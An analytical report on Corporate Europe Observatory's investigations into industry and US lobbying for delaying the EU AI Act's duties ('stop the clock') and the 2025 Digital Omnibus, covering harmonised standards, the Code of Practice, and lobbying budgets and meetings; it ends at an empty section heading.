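# Corporate Europe Observatory on "stop the clock" and the Digital Omnibus, 2025

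## The Observatory, the AI Act's timetable and the meaning of "stop the clock"

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses, places strict duties on a larger group of systems and leaves most others alone. The EU adopted it in 2024 with a timetable that spread its duties over three years. During 2025, before most of those duties applied, companies, trade associations and the US government pressed the EU to delay parts of it. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would, among other things, postpone the Act's strictest duties. Corporate Europe Observatory (the Observatory), a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, reported on that pressure and argued that it had shaped the package.

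### The Observatory and its methods

Olivier Hoedeman, the Observatory's research and campaign coordinator, co-founded it in 1997, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Besides technology, the Observatory works on farming, energy, trade and finance. In an appeal to donors, it states that it takes no money from the EU or corporations and that individual supporters increasingly make its work possible. The EU and corporations are the funders most likely to compromise research on EU lobbying, but the statement does not list the Observatory's actual funders.

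Corporate Europe Observatory's *Who we are* page describes a "research and campaign group", and several of its staff have the title "researcher and campaigner". The group often combines research and campaigning in one document. Its December 2023 press statement, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, gave a figure for industry's share of lobby meetings and compared the largest technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose lobbyists eventually lost their access to health officials. Readers can check the figure against public records, but the group chose what to count and drew its conclusion as a campaigner. The same caution applies to the trade associations on the other side.

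Much of the Observatory's raw material is public. Lobbying organisations declare their own budgets, staff and interests in the Transparency Register, an EU database, so a total for the industry is only as accurate as their declarations. Senior Commission officials and members of the European Parliament also publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists, which the Observatory uses to work out who got meetings. Counting these meetings measures access, but doesn't show what anyone said or whether it changed the law.

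The Observatory needs documents for that. EU law gives the public a right to request them from the institutions, and in 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory used a freedom of information request to obtain a paper in which Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of detailed changes to the AI Act. But on 12 May 2025 the group asked the Commission which organisations employed the experts writing technical standards for the Act, and according to the Commission's later account, its officials answered on 28 August that they held no documents with that information.

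Leaks and interviews fill some of the gaps. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 with the German group LobbyControl, drew on confidential papers that Microsoft and Google had sent to member states. A leaked paper is good evidence of what a company wanted, but weaker evidence that its lobbying caused the outcome. Many interviewees in these investigations are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they said.

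### The timetable in the law as adopted

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring came first, in February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind chatbots, came next. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a law firm's news report, gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for these duties and August 2026 for the rules on high-risk AI systems.

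The Act places strict duties on high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, credit or education, or because it is a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The product-related ones were due in August 2027, and only then would the whole Act apply. The Digital Omnibus was intended to move both dates.

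The Act provided for a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Code as key to putting the Act into effect. According to the Commission, as reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews), signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than showing compliance another way. The Code was due on 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, which left providers about three weeks before the duties began.

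### Why the high-risk duties depend on harmonised standards

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of standard-setting, cites an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of AI systems fall into the AI Act's high-risk class. Providers of these systems must manage risks, govern their training data, and meet requirements on accuracy and transparency. Before selling a system, they must have it assessed for conformity with the Act, though most may do this themselves.

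The Act gives few criteria for judging whether a system meets its requirements. Article 9, for instance, allows a system on the market if the risk remaining after mitigation is "acceptable", but provides no measure of acceptability. The Act also does not specify how much bias a system may show, or when a dataset represents the population well enough. Lawmakers left such matters to harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request. A company that follows them receives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities initially assume it complies with the law.

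The EU has regulated products this way since 1985. For AI, the Commission sent its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies that bring together the national ones. Experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, draft the standards, and national delegations vote on them. The Commission then checks each standard against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies only from then. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* adds, based on Article 40, that the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question.

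Companies don't have to follow harmonised standards, but in practice doing so can be the only way to demonstrate compliance, as the European Ombudsman's letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out in September 2025. (The Ombudsman investigates complaints about maladministration in EU institutions.) The letter also cited a 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", although private bodies write them. Without a standard, a provider has to decide for itself what acceptable risk means, and an inspector may disagree. The Observatory itself noted that late standards would create uncertainty, particularly for smaller companies.

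The standards were late. The European Commission had wanted them in 2025. When its officials reviewed every draft in February of that year, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had not yet published a reference to any harmonised standard for the Act. So the companies that asked for more time could point to a real difficulty that would have existed without any lobbying in Brussels.

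It is harder to say whether industry helped create the difficulty. Part of the lost time went on a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert on the committee told the Observatory that large technology companies had pushed hard to reuse it. The Commission found it unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Observatory says the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately slowing the European committee to keep the work at international level, where the companies are stronger. The Observatory offers no document to support that, and a company may prefer one worldwide standard simply because it is cheaper to follow.

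Article 41 of the Act also offers an alternative to postponing the duties when standards are late, by allowing the Commission to write its own "common specifications". Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* urged it to do so once it was clear that the standards would miss the August deadline. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no such plan at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gap.

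### What it means to stop the clock

"Stop the clock" is Brussels shorthand for a short amending law that postpones the date on which duties already adopted begin to apply. The definition of a high-risk system, the requirements on providers and the fines for breaking them stay the same, and duties that already apply continue. The Commission can propose such a law, but the European Parliament and the Council, made up of the member states' governments, must adopt it before the original date, or the duties take effect on schedule.

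The EU had used "stop the clock" earlier in 2025 for its corporate sustainability laws, which require companies to report on their social and environmental impact and to look for abuses in their supply chains. Pinsent Masons reported that the Polish government then suggested doing the same for digital laws, including the enforcement provisions of the AI Act, in proposals sent to the Council in early summer.

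Delaying the duties looks like a modest step, and it suits a company waiting for a missing standard. But the people whom the duties would protect, such as job applicants screened by an algorithm, go without that protection for as long as the delay lasts. A delay also gives lawmakers time to rewrite the duties before anyone has had to obey them. The sustainability laws are the obvious precedent, because the Commission proposed substantive cuts to them as well as a delay. Lazaro Cabrera (2025), in *Europe’s Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, argued that those changes stripped the laws of their core purpose and that the Commission had made them without open consultation. Lazaro Cabrera works for the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, which campaigns for digital rights, and was writing to prevent the same outcome for the AI Act. The chief executives also linked pausing to rewriting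 in their letter of July 2025, which asked for a two-year pause partly to allow "further simplification of the new rules".

### The Observatory's AI Act work before the summer of 2025

The Observatory had already published a report on the Act, *Byte by byte*, in 2023, while Parliament, Council and Commission were negotiating the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year and found that 86 per cent were with industry; for members of the European Parliament the share was 66 per cent. The group argued that this access was helping companies to keep the most advanced models out of the law. In a joint statement of March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave 78 per cent instead of 86 for the same year, in a sentence that could refer either to meetings or to officials, and did not explain the change. The lower figure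 might come from a later count covering the whole year, and industry has a large majority on either figure.

*Bias baked in* followed in January 2025. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who claimed to take part. It found 143, of whom 54 (38 per cent) worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, making 55 per cent together. More than half of the company representatives were from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones, including four current employees each of Microsoft and IBM. The report relied on interviews to argue that a few giants dominated the committee, which these numbers alone do not show. Committee insiders described multinationals joining several national delegations at once, and one recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions who turned out to have the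 same line manager.

In January 2025, the European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory* (2025) that there were more than 200 experts and accepted that industry was in the majority, which it called a functional feature of highly technical work. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it instead cited a questionnaire from within the committee, begun in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The Observatory's count is hard to compare with the questionnaire. The Observatory missed at least 57 people and could not confirm every claim of membership, while the Commission gave no response rate, and some of its independents may be people whom the Observatory would have counted as consultants. The Commission also conceded that it had no official statistics.

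The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, and the decision came on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It judged that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but asked the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision supports the Observatory's complaint about secrecy more than its charge that the Commission had failed in its duty.

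*Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025, examined the Code of Practice. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission were drafting the Code, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. The companies whose models it would cover also had their own workshops with the chairs, which civil society groups could not attend. The Observatory said those groups followed crowded online meetings in which they could not unmute themselves. Google had complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers, and the Commission denied that companies had better access.

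The best evidence in the investigation is that Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of risks that providers must address to a list of optional ones. The drafters did so in the third draft. The shared wording is hard to explain without coordination. The change fits the Observatory's account of successful lobbying, but the investigation contains no explanation from the drafters, and other participants may have wanted the same thing. When the final text came out in July, the trade association CCIA Europe still called it a disproportionate burden on AI providers (*AI Act*, 2025).

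The investigation also looked at the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the drafting. One of them, the French firm Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and works closely with several model providers. On 4 June 2025 the Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the Ombudsman that this was a conflict of interest, separately from the later complaint on standards. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet (2025) set out their argument that the Commission's own tender had ruled out bidders with conflicting interests that might affect the work. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters, a limited role that gave them some influence over what the drafters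 read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the Observatory consulted, was more cautious, saying that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that much depended on whether the firms had declared them and what the Commission had done to check.

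## The requests for a pause and the pressure from Washington

The Code of Practice was a month overdue when companies and governments began asking for delays to other parts of the AI Act as well. Four requests came between 2 June and 3 July 2025, differing in which duties to delay and for how long. The US government was pressing the EU during the same months, mostly over the Code and digital regulation in general.

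### Who asked for what

DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include all the largest American technology companies, made the most precise request. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025), dated 4 June, proposed that each high-risk requirement should apply only 12 months after publication of the relevant harmonised standard. The association cited estimates from JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, that the full set might not be ready before December 2026. On that estimate, the last high-risk requirements would have applied from about December 2027 at the earliest.

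Besides the delay, DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the database in which providers must register high-risk systems, and to exempt general-purpose models already on the market unless they changed significantly. It also wanted to delete the Commission's fallback power to write common specifications.

Poland held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2025. Its note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), listed ideas that stakeholders had repeatedly put forward. One was to reuse the stop-the-clock mechanism from the sustainability laws where "compliance tools like standards are not available", for example in the AI Act. Poland did not suggest how long the pause should last. It had gathered views partly at a roundtable on 10 April. A footnote lists the 13 industry groups that attended,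 including DigitalEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, but no consumer or civil rights group. Poland did not say who had suggested stopping the clock, but its note is good evidence of how an industry idea reached the EU's governments.

Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, promoted the idea of a pause in public session on 6 June, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Other ministers were split. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Czechia's deputy industry minister wanted a two-year delay for everything not yet in force, while Spain's digital minister spoke of "synchronizing our clocks" and opposed stopping any of them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU should not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines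 were late. Standerski then told MLex, a regulatory news service, that any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools were ready. He also warned against an unconditional pause, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (2025).

CCIA Europe, which represents large and mainly American companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked the EU's heads of government on 26 June, the day they met in Brussels, to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". It singled out the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to take effect on 2 August and which several of its members would have to meet. It did not specify at that point how long the pause should last. Reuters' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* reported that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called the rules "confusing" and had also asked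 for a pause.

In their letter of 3 July, the chief executives asked for the most, a two-year delay to both the high-risk duties of August 2026 and the general-purpose model duties, which were then 30 days away. In the text published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, they complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and of guidelines and standards that were still in preparation. They also wanted the delay used to simplify the rules, and told the Commission they had detailed proposals ready.

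Reports differ on the number of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025), citing the Financial Times, gave 44 companies. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) gave 46 executives, and Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*, gave 49 business leaders. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* also counted 46, but described them as companies, forums and associations. The most likely explanation is that signatures kept arriving and some reporters left out the associations. The list on the initiative's website has since grown to 58 names, including five associations and the initiative itself.

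Nearly all the companies that signed are European, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, and none of the American technology giants did. Until then, according to heise online, large US companies had done most of the lobbying against the Act. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads the initiative, but Airbus and Mercedes-Benz are unlikely to be acting on Silicon Valley's behalf. The signatories' interests also differ. Mistral makes general-purpose models and faced the August duties itself, whereas an airline such as Lufthansa mainly uses AI.

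### The case for delay

Late standards are the best argument for a delay. If the first ones appeared in mid-2026, as the committee's estimates suggested, companies would have only a few weeks to study them, adapt their systems and train their staff before the high-risk duties began on 2 August. Some requirements would have no standard. DigitalEurope acknowledged that companies could show compliance in other ways, but at a higher cost and without the presumption of conformity.

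Governments accepted the premise that standards for high-risk AI systems were late. Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* describes a note of 23 September in which Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, confirmed the delay. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause in Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. She asked of companies without standards, "if they can't comply, what's the point?"

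Other parts of the system were also behind. Andrews reported that some countries had yet to choose a lead regulator. Products such as medical devices often need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products. DigitalEurope cited an estimate that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek authorisation under the AI Act, so a manufacturer could finish its own work on time and still have to wait for a certificate. The EU had already postponed its medical devices law by a year in April 2020 because of the pandemic and similar delays in authorising notified bodies.

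Complaints about the deadlines predate the lobbying of 2025. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations on the Act that its deadlines were too short. Zenner still wanted regulators to implement the law as best they could, and thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to give up its plans at the first opposition.

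For general-purpose models, the missing tool was the Code, which still had no final text when the chief executives wrote.

The AI Act also overlaps with other EU laws. In an example from Poland's note, a company that uses algorithms to allocate work would need risk assessments under both the AI Act and the EU's law on platform work, on different cycles and for different authorities. Stakeholders also asked how to reconcile data protection law, which requires companies to minimise personal data, with the need for data to train AI systems and correct their bias.

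A delay does not remove an overlap, though. It also does not reduce the initial costs of €300,000 to €400,000 that Helzer and Torres (2025) cited for small developers of high-risk systems when they endorsed Poland's idea for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group. Those complaints are reasons to amend the Act. The late standards are enough to justify a delay, but only of the high-risk duties, and only until companies have had time to apply the standards. The chief executives went well beyond that by asking for a fixed two-year delay of both sets of duties.

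### The replies, and who delayed the standards

Bram Vranken, a researcher at the Observatory, answered that the Commission's "misguided obsession with competitiveness and deregulation" was endangering fundamental rights for the benefit of Big Tech. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported the comment and his argument that any delay would suit companies that wanted less regulation altogether. That is a fair description of CCIA Europe's members, but it fits the signatories of the chief executives' letter less well and doesn't address the missing standards.

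Vranken made a better point later, in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warning that some companies might rush risky systems onto the market before a postponed deadline. They have a reason to do so, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore adds to the number of systems that may stay outside the rules for years. Vranken gave no example of a company that had rushed a system out for this reason.

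Opponents of a pause replied jointly on 9 July in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* that more than 50 organisations backed the letter; the published version lists 43 organisations and nine individuals. The Observatory signed it, and the letter's notes cite the Observatory's work four times. The signatories asked the Commission to enforce the Act as adopted and to propose no changes without an impact assessment and a public consultation. They found it "especially regrettable" that industry cited late standards as a reason for a pause, because they held industry mainly responsible for the delay.

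The letter gives no separate source for that accusation, but it cites *Bias baked in*, whose best evidence is the dispute over reusing ISO/IEC 42001. DigitalEurope's paper unintentionally supports the Observatory's side of that dispute. To justify a longer timetable, the association said that existing international standards "cannot simply be reused or slightly adapted" for the AI Act. If the Observatory's source is right, large technology companies had argued nearly the opposite on the committee.

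Calling industry "mainly responsible" for the delay is still too strong. The dispute concerned one part of the work. The committee got its instructions in May 2023, before the EU had agreed the law's final text, and the problems of detail and scope that the Commission found in the drafts in February 2025 are to be expected in a new and difficult field. Blaming industry as a whole is also too broad, since a small firm that needs a standard to sell its product may have had no part in delaying it.

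The signatories' distrust of the incentives was better founded. Bertuzzi noted that a postponement could let companies slow down their work on the standards. DigitalEurope's version would have made this worse, since no duty could begin until a standard existed and the Commission could no longer write a substitute. With so many company experts on the committee, companies that disliked the duties would have gained considerable influence over their starting date. Standerski conceded that some people feared a conditional date would never arrive. Virkkunen told ministers that the talk of delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. The chief executives' fixed pause would have avoided the risks of a conditional date, but it might have lasted longer than necessary.

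### The Commission's refusal in July

The Commission rejected the chief executives' request within a day. "There is no grace period, there is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 4 July, explaining that the deadlines were legal obligations. It had little choice over the general-purpose model duties, because only a new law could move their date and Bertuzzi had reported that the Commission's proposal was not due until the last quarter of the year. Standerski had suggested a workaround, in which the Commission would informally promise not to take governments to court for failing to apply the rules, but nothing came of it publicly. The Commission published the Code on 10 July and the duties began on schedule on 2 August, although the Act did not allow it to fine providers until a year later.

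The Commission refused to pause only the duties it no longer had time to delay, and left open a delay to later ones. Another spokesperson said at about the same time that "all options remain open" for the coming simplification package. Bertuzzi had already understood in June that internal discussions of a delay concerned only the high-risk duties, which were then more than a year away. By 7 November Regnier was describing a "reflection" on delaying targeted parts of the Act, and twelve days later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties.

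### Pressure from Washington

The US government's public criticism began before any of these requests. Vice President JD Vance warned at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, according to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*. He also said it would be a "terrible mistake" for European countries to tighten the screws on American technology companies, according to Fortune (2025).

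Verdict, relying on earlier press reports, says that the US Mission to the EU formally lobbied Brussels in the spring against adopting the Code. Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act already suspected that the Commission was giving way. In March they wrote to Virkkunen to protest that the third draft of the Code made tests for risks to democracy and fundamental rights voluntary. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Fortune that there was pressure from the United States and that it would be "very naive" to think such concessions could satisfy the Trump administration. Benifei was well placed to judge, but this was a politician's interpretation, and he cited no specific contact between Washington and the drafters.

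TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules* describes President Trump's repeated tariff threats against countries whose regulations, in his view, discriminate against American technology. Verdict applies this language to the AI Act, but Trump's post of 25 August 2025 named digital taxes, digital services laws and digital market rules, and did not mention the Act. Four days earlier, the EU and the US had issued a joint statement on their trade deal, in which both undertook to address unjustified digital trade barriers. That statement does not mention the AI Act either. The threats gave the Commission a reason to avoid disputes over any digital law, which may well have mattered, but they were not a request to postpone the Act's high-risk duties.

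On 7 November, the Financial Times made the most direct connection between the changes and Washington. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the newspaper had seen a draft of the Commission's changes and interviewed an unnamed senior EU official. The draft is solid evidence that the Commission was considering measures such as a one-year grace period for some high-risk systems. Its stated reason was to let companies adapt "without disrupting the market". Only the official linked the changes to Washington, saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible adjustments to the Act. "Engaging" could mean anything from hearing complaints to negotiating the wording.

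The Commission answered on the record the same day. In Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025), Regnier said that the EU listens to concerns but that a third country does not decide its rules. He thus denied that Washington took the decision, which few people had alleged, but left open whether it had influence. He attributed the concerns the EU was considering to "the industry" and "our member states", which amounts to an open acknowledgement that it was listening to industry.

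*The Washington Effect*, an analysis from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, offers another explanation, which is that the new Commission had taken office committed to competitiveness and simpler rules. The Commission's political guidelines date from July 2024, before Trump's re-election. The Commission therefore already wanted to cut regulation when the American pressure came, and the public record does not show how much difference that pressure made.

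Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl wrote in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) that a year-long campaign by the Trump administration and Big Tech to delay the Act had "clearly paid off". Their evidence on the companies consisted of extracts from responses to the Commission's consultation. CCIA Europe now specified a delay of at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards became available. Meta called it "critical to first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act, and wanted to use the time for "meaningful reforms". Meta, an American company, had not signed the chief executives' letter, but it made much the same demand in its response. The responses were already public, and the two groups found the relevant passages and put them together.

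The joint analysis adds no letter, minutes or interview of its own about pressure from Washington, but quotes Politico's judgement that Washington was "setting the pace on deregulation in Europe". Vranken went further in Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure as Big Tech Lobbying Targets GDPR*, saying that large technology firms had "tapped into the Trump administration's hostility towards the EU". That is plausible, given that the US Chamber of Commerce was arguing in June that the Act penalised American developers, but a shared position doesn't show that companies asked the administration to intervene. The joint analysis also omits the chief executives' letter, the governments that wanted a delay and the question of whether the standards were late, so a reader who relied on it alone would think the pause was an almost entirely American project.

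## What the Observatory found about lobbying money and access

The Observatory argues that American technology companies were behind the pause, citing in part what they spend in Brussels and whom they meet there. On 29 October 2025 it published figures on both in *Big Tech lobby budgets hit record levels*, a study with LobbyControl. Euronews reported that the Commission, which would propose the Digital Omnibus three weeks later, was still saying at the time that it was not considering a pause.

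### The spending figures

The two groups added up the lobbying spending that technology companies and their associations declare in the Transparency Register. Registrants give a range instead of an exact sum, so the groups used the lowest value of each range, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a German news report in translation. For the bottom range, up to €10,000, they used €5,000. By this method, the industry spends at least €151 million a year. The same method gave €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, so spending rose 55.6 per cent in four years, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high* (2025).

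Using the lowest value in each range keeps the total conservative, but it can distort the trend for a single company. A small increase that moves a budget into the next range looks like an increase of the whole range. Across several hundred registrants, these distortions should mostly even out.

The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report* reports that the number of lobbyists also rose, from 699 to 890 full-time equivalents. The groups pointed out that this is more than the 720 members of the European Parliament, but the comparison is not very informative because lobbyists also work on the Commission and the national governments. The headcount is more useful for interpreting the rise in spending, because it shows that spending per lobbyist went up by only about 5 per cent, from €162,000 to €170,000. Most of the extra budget therefore went along with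 extra lobbyists, and inflation alone cannot explain the rise in total spending.

Meta declared the most lobbying spending, €10 million, followed by Microsoft, Apple and Amazon with €7 million each. Qualcomm, Google, DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung complete the top ten. Seven of the ten are American companies, and many of the companies on the list are also members of DigitalEurope. The ten declared €49 million in total, more than the ten largest spenders in pharmaceuticals, finance or the car industry, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

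MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high in first half of 2025* dates the record to the period in which the study counted meetings, but budgets in the register lag behind. The groups' previous update, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), cited Apple's budget for 2022. If the lag was the same in 2025, companies spent most of the €151 million in 2024, before anyone had publicly asked to stop the clock on the AI Act. The total therefore describes the industry's lobbying capacity when the campaign began, and is a poor measure of what the campaign cost.

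### More lobbyists on the register, or bigger budgets?

Total lobbying spending can grow because more organisations register or because each one spends more. Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* reports 612 registrants for 2021. The groups counted 651 in 2023 and 733 in 2025. Dividing each study's total by its number of registrants gives the average spending per registrant.

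| Study | Registrants | Minimum total | Average per registrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 | €97 million | €158,000 |
| 2023 | 651 | €113 million | €174,000 |
| 2025 | 733 | €151 million | €206,000 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the number of registrants rose by about 13 per cent and the average budget by about 19 per cent. At the 2023 average, the 82 additional registrants would account for roughly €14 million of the €38 million increase, and higher spending per registrant would account for the other €24 million. The newcomers' share is probably smaller, because a few very large budgets raise the average and a typical newcomer will declare less. Some newcomers may also have lobbied for years before they registered, so their budgets would not all be new spending. Most of the growth still looks like a real increase in spending.

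Three quarters of the increase came from outside the top ten spenders. The top ten's total rose by €9 million from €40 million in 2023, or a little over a fifth, while everyone else's rose by about 40 per cent, from €73 million to €102 million. The top ten's share of all spending therefore fell slightly, from 35 to 32 per cent. Growth within the ten was very uneven. Amazon added €4.2 million, more than doubling its budget, while Microsoft and Meta added €2 million each and DigitalEurope €1.2 million. Those four increases together slightly exceed the rise for the whole group. The headline "Big Tech lobby budgets hit record levels" is accurate, but a reader could easily think Big Tech accounts for the whole €151 million, when it accounts for less than a third.

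The total covers everything the digital industry lobbies on, including competition rules, content moderation, telecoms and data protection. Registrants declare one budget for all of it, so the total does not show how much they spent lobbying on the AI Act. The groups found that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex, but that ranking does not include a sum in euros.

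The companies' own declarations leave out some lobbying. In an earlier study of five large technology firms, Transparency International EU found that they paid 26 consultancies and law firms between €3 million and nearly €8 million a year, which the firms' in-house totals do not automatically include. Lobbying spending has continued to grow since. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026), which uses a narrower measure, reports a total of €73 million for technology companies and associations with budgets of at least €1 million, and a further rise of €2 million at Amazon.

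### Three meetings a day

For the first half of 2025, the groups counted 146 meetings between Big Tech representatives and the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament. Marinescu (2025) gives the same figures in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. The groups described this as an average of three lobbying meetings a day, which is correct if only working days are counted (378 meetings over about 125 days). The average over all days in the half-year is about two.

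AI rules and the Code of Practice were often on the agenda, according to Digital Watch. This is unsurprising, since experts were drafting the Code and the first requests for a pause arrived during those months. It also means the access figures are more closely tied to the AI Act than the budgets are. The count does not show how many of the meetings dealt with a delay.

Comparing these numbers with earlier years is risky because part of any increase in recorded Commission meetings since December 2024 comes from better disclosure. That month, the Commission adopted rules under which staff in management posts, not only Commissioners and the most senior officials, publish their meetings with lobbyists. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* describes how much more information these records now contain.

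Shares of meetings are a safer measure than totals, because wider disclosure should affect everybody's meetings. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) cites the shares that the Observatory calculated in a spring 2026 report. In 2025, 84 per cent of the meetings held by the 13 Commissioners involved in simplification were with business and 7.8 per cent were with civil society. Valdis Dombrovskis, one of the three Commissioners who presented the Digital Omnibus, met business in 182 of his 184 meetings. That is hard to defend for a Commissioner whose proposals also affect consumers and workers, even though Brussels has many more companies than campaign groups and an even split would be strange to expect.

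### Reality checks

These counts leave out reality checks, a kind of meeting the Commission used to prepare the Digital Omnibus. In these meetings, officials ask practitioners they have selected about difficulties in applying EU rules. The Commission's 2025 paper on simplification names "practitioners in companies" as the main participants.

The December 2024 rules on publishing meetings exempt those in which outsiders respond to "direct and specific requests" from the Commission for factual information, data or expertise. The Commission says this exemption covers reality checks, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry into transparency of Commission’s ‘reality checks’ with stakeholders* (2026).

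The Observatory wrote about these workshops in November 2025, in an article on what it called the Commission's "secretive meetings with industry". The Commission's digital department, DG Connect, had held five of them in September as part of its work on the package. On 16 October Vranken requested the names of the organisations that were invited or attended. On 6 November, the day its answer was due, the department extended its deadline to 27 November, eight days after the Commission was due to present the package, because it needed to consult other departments. Vranken objected that the law allows an extension only in exceptional cases, such as a request for very long documents, and that he had asked only for affiliations. The department then replied with four attachments, and he thanked it for the "quick follow-up".

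Getting an answer to even a simple question about who attended took more than three weeks and an argument. The delay mattered because this information is most useful before a proposal appears, when other groups can still ask for a hearing.

The Observatory's most detailed attendance figures come from its spring 2026 report, which covers 22 reality checks, workshops on subjects ranging from chemicals to supply chains. Seven had only business participants, and three more were over 90 per cent business. Eight had no civil society participants. On average, business made up 79 per cent of participants. Because only five of the workshops were digital, we can't infer the balance at those five from the overall average, or assume that the seven business-only meetings were about AI.

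The format is also designed to produce a business majority. The people who know how long a conformity assessment takes, or which two laws require the same paperwork, mostly work for companies. If officials wanted only that kind of information, compliance staff would be a reasonable source, and 79 per cent would be no scandal. But officials can easily move from asking which rules cause companies trouble to asking which rules should change. Companies can describe what a duty costs them, but they are badly placed to describe what it does for the job applicants or patients it protects, so who is missing from a workshop matters a great deal once officials ask the second question.

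The same report covers implementation dialogues, which every Commissioner must hold at least twice a year to hear about problems with existing rules. Business made up 71.1 per cent of the participants and civil society 11.3 per cent, so the imbalance was a little smaller there.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman and the Commission's defence

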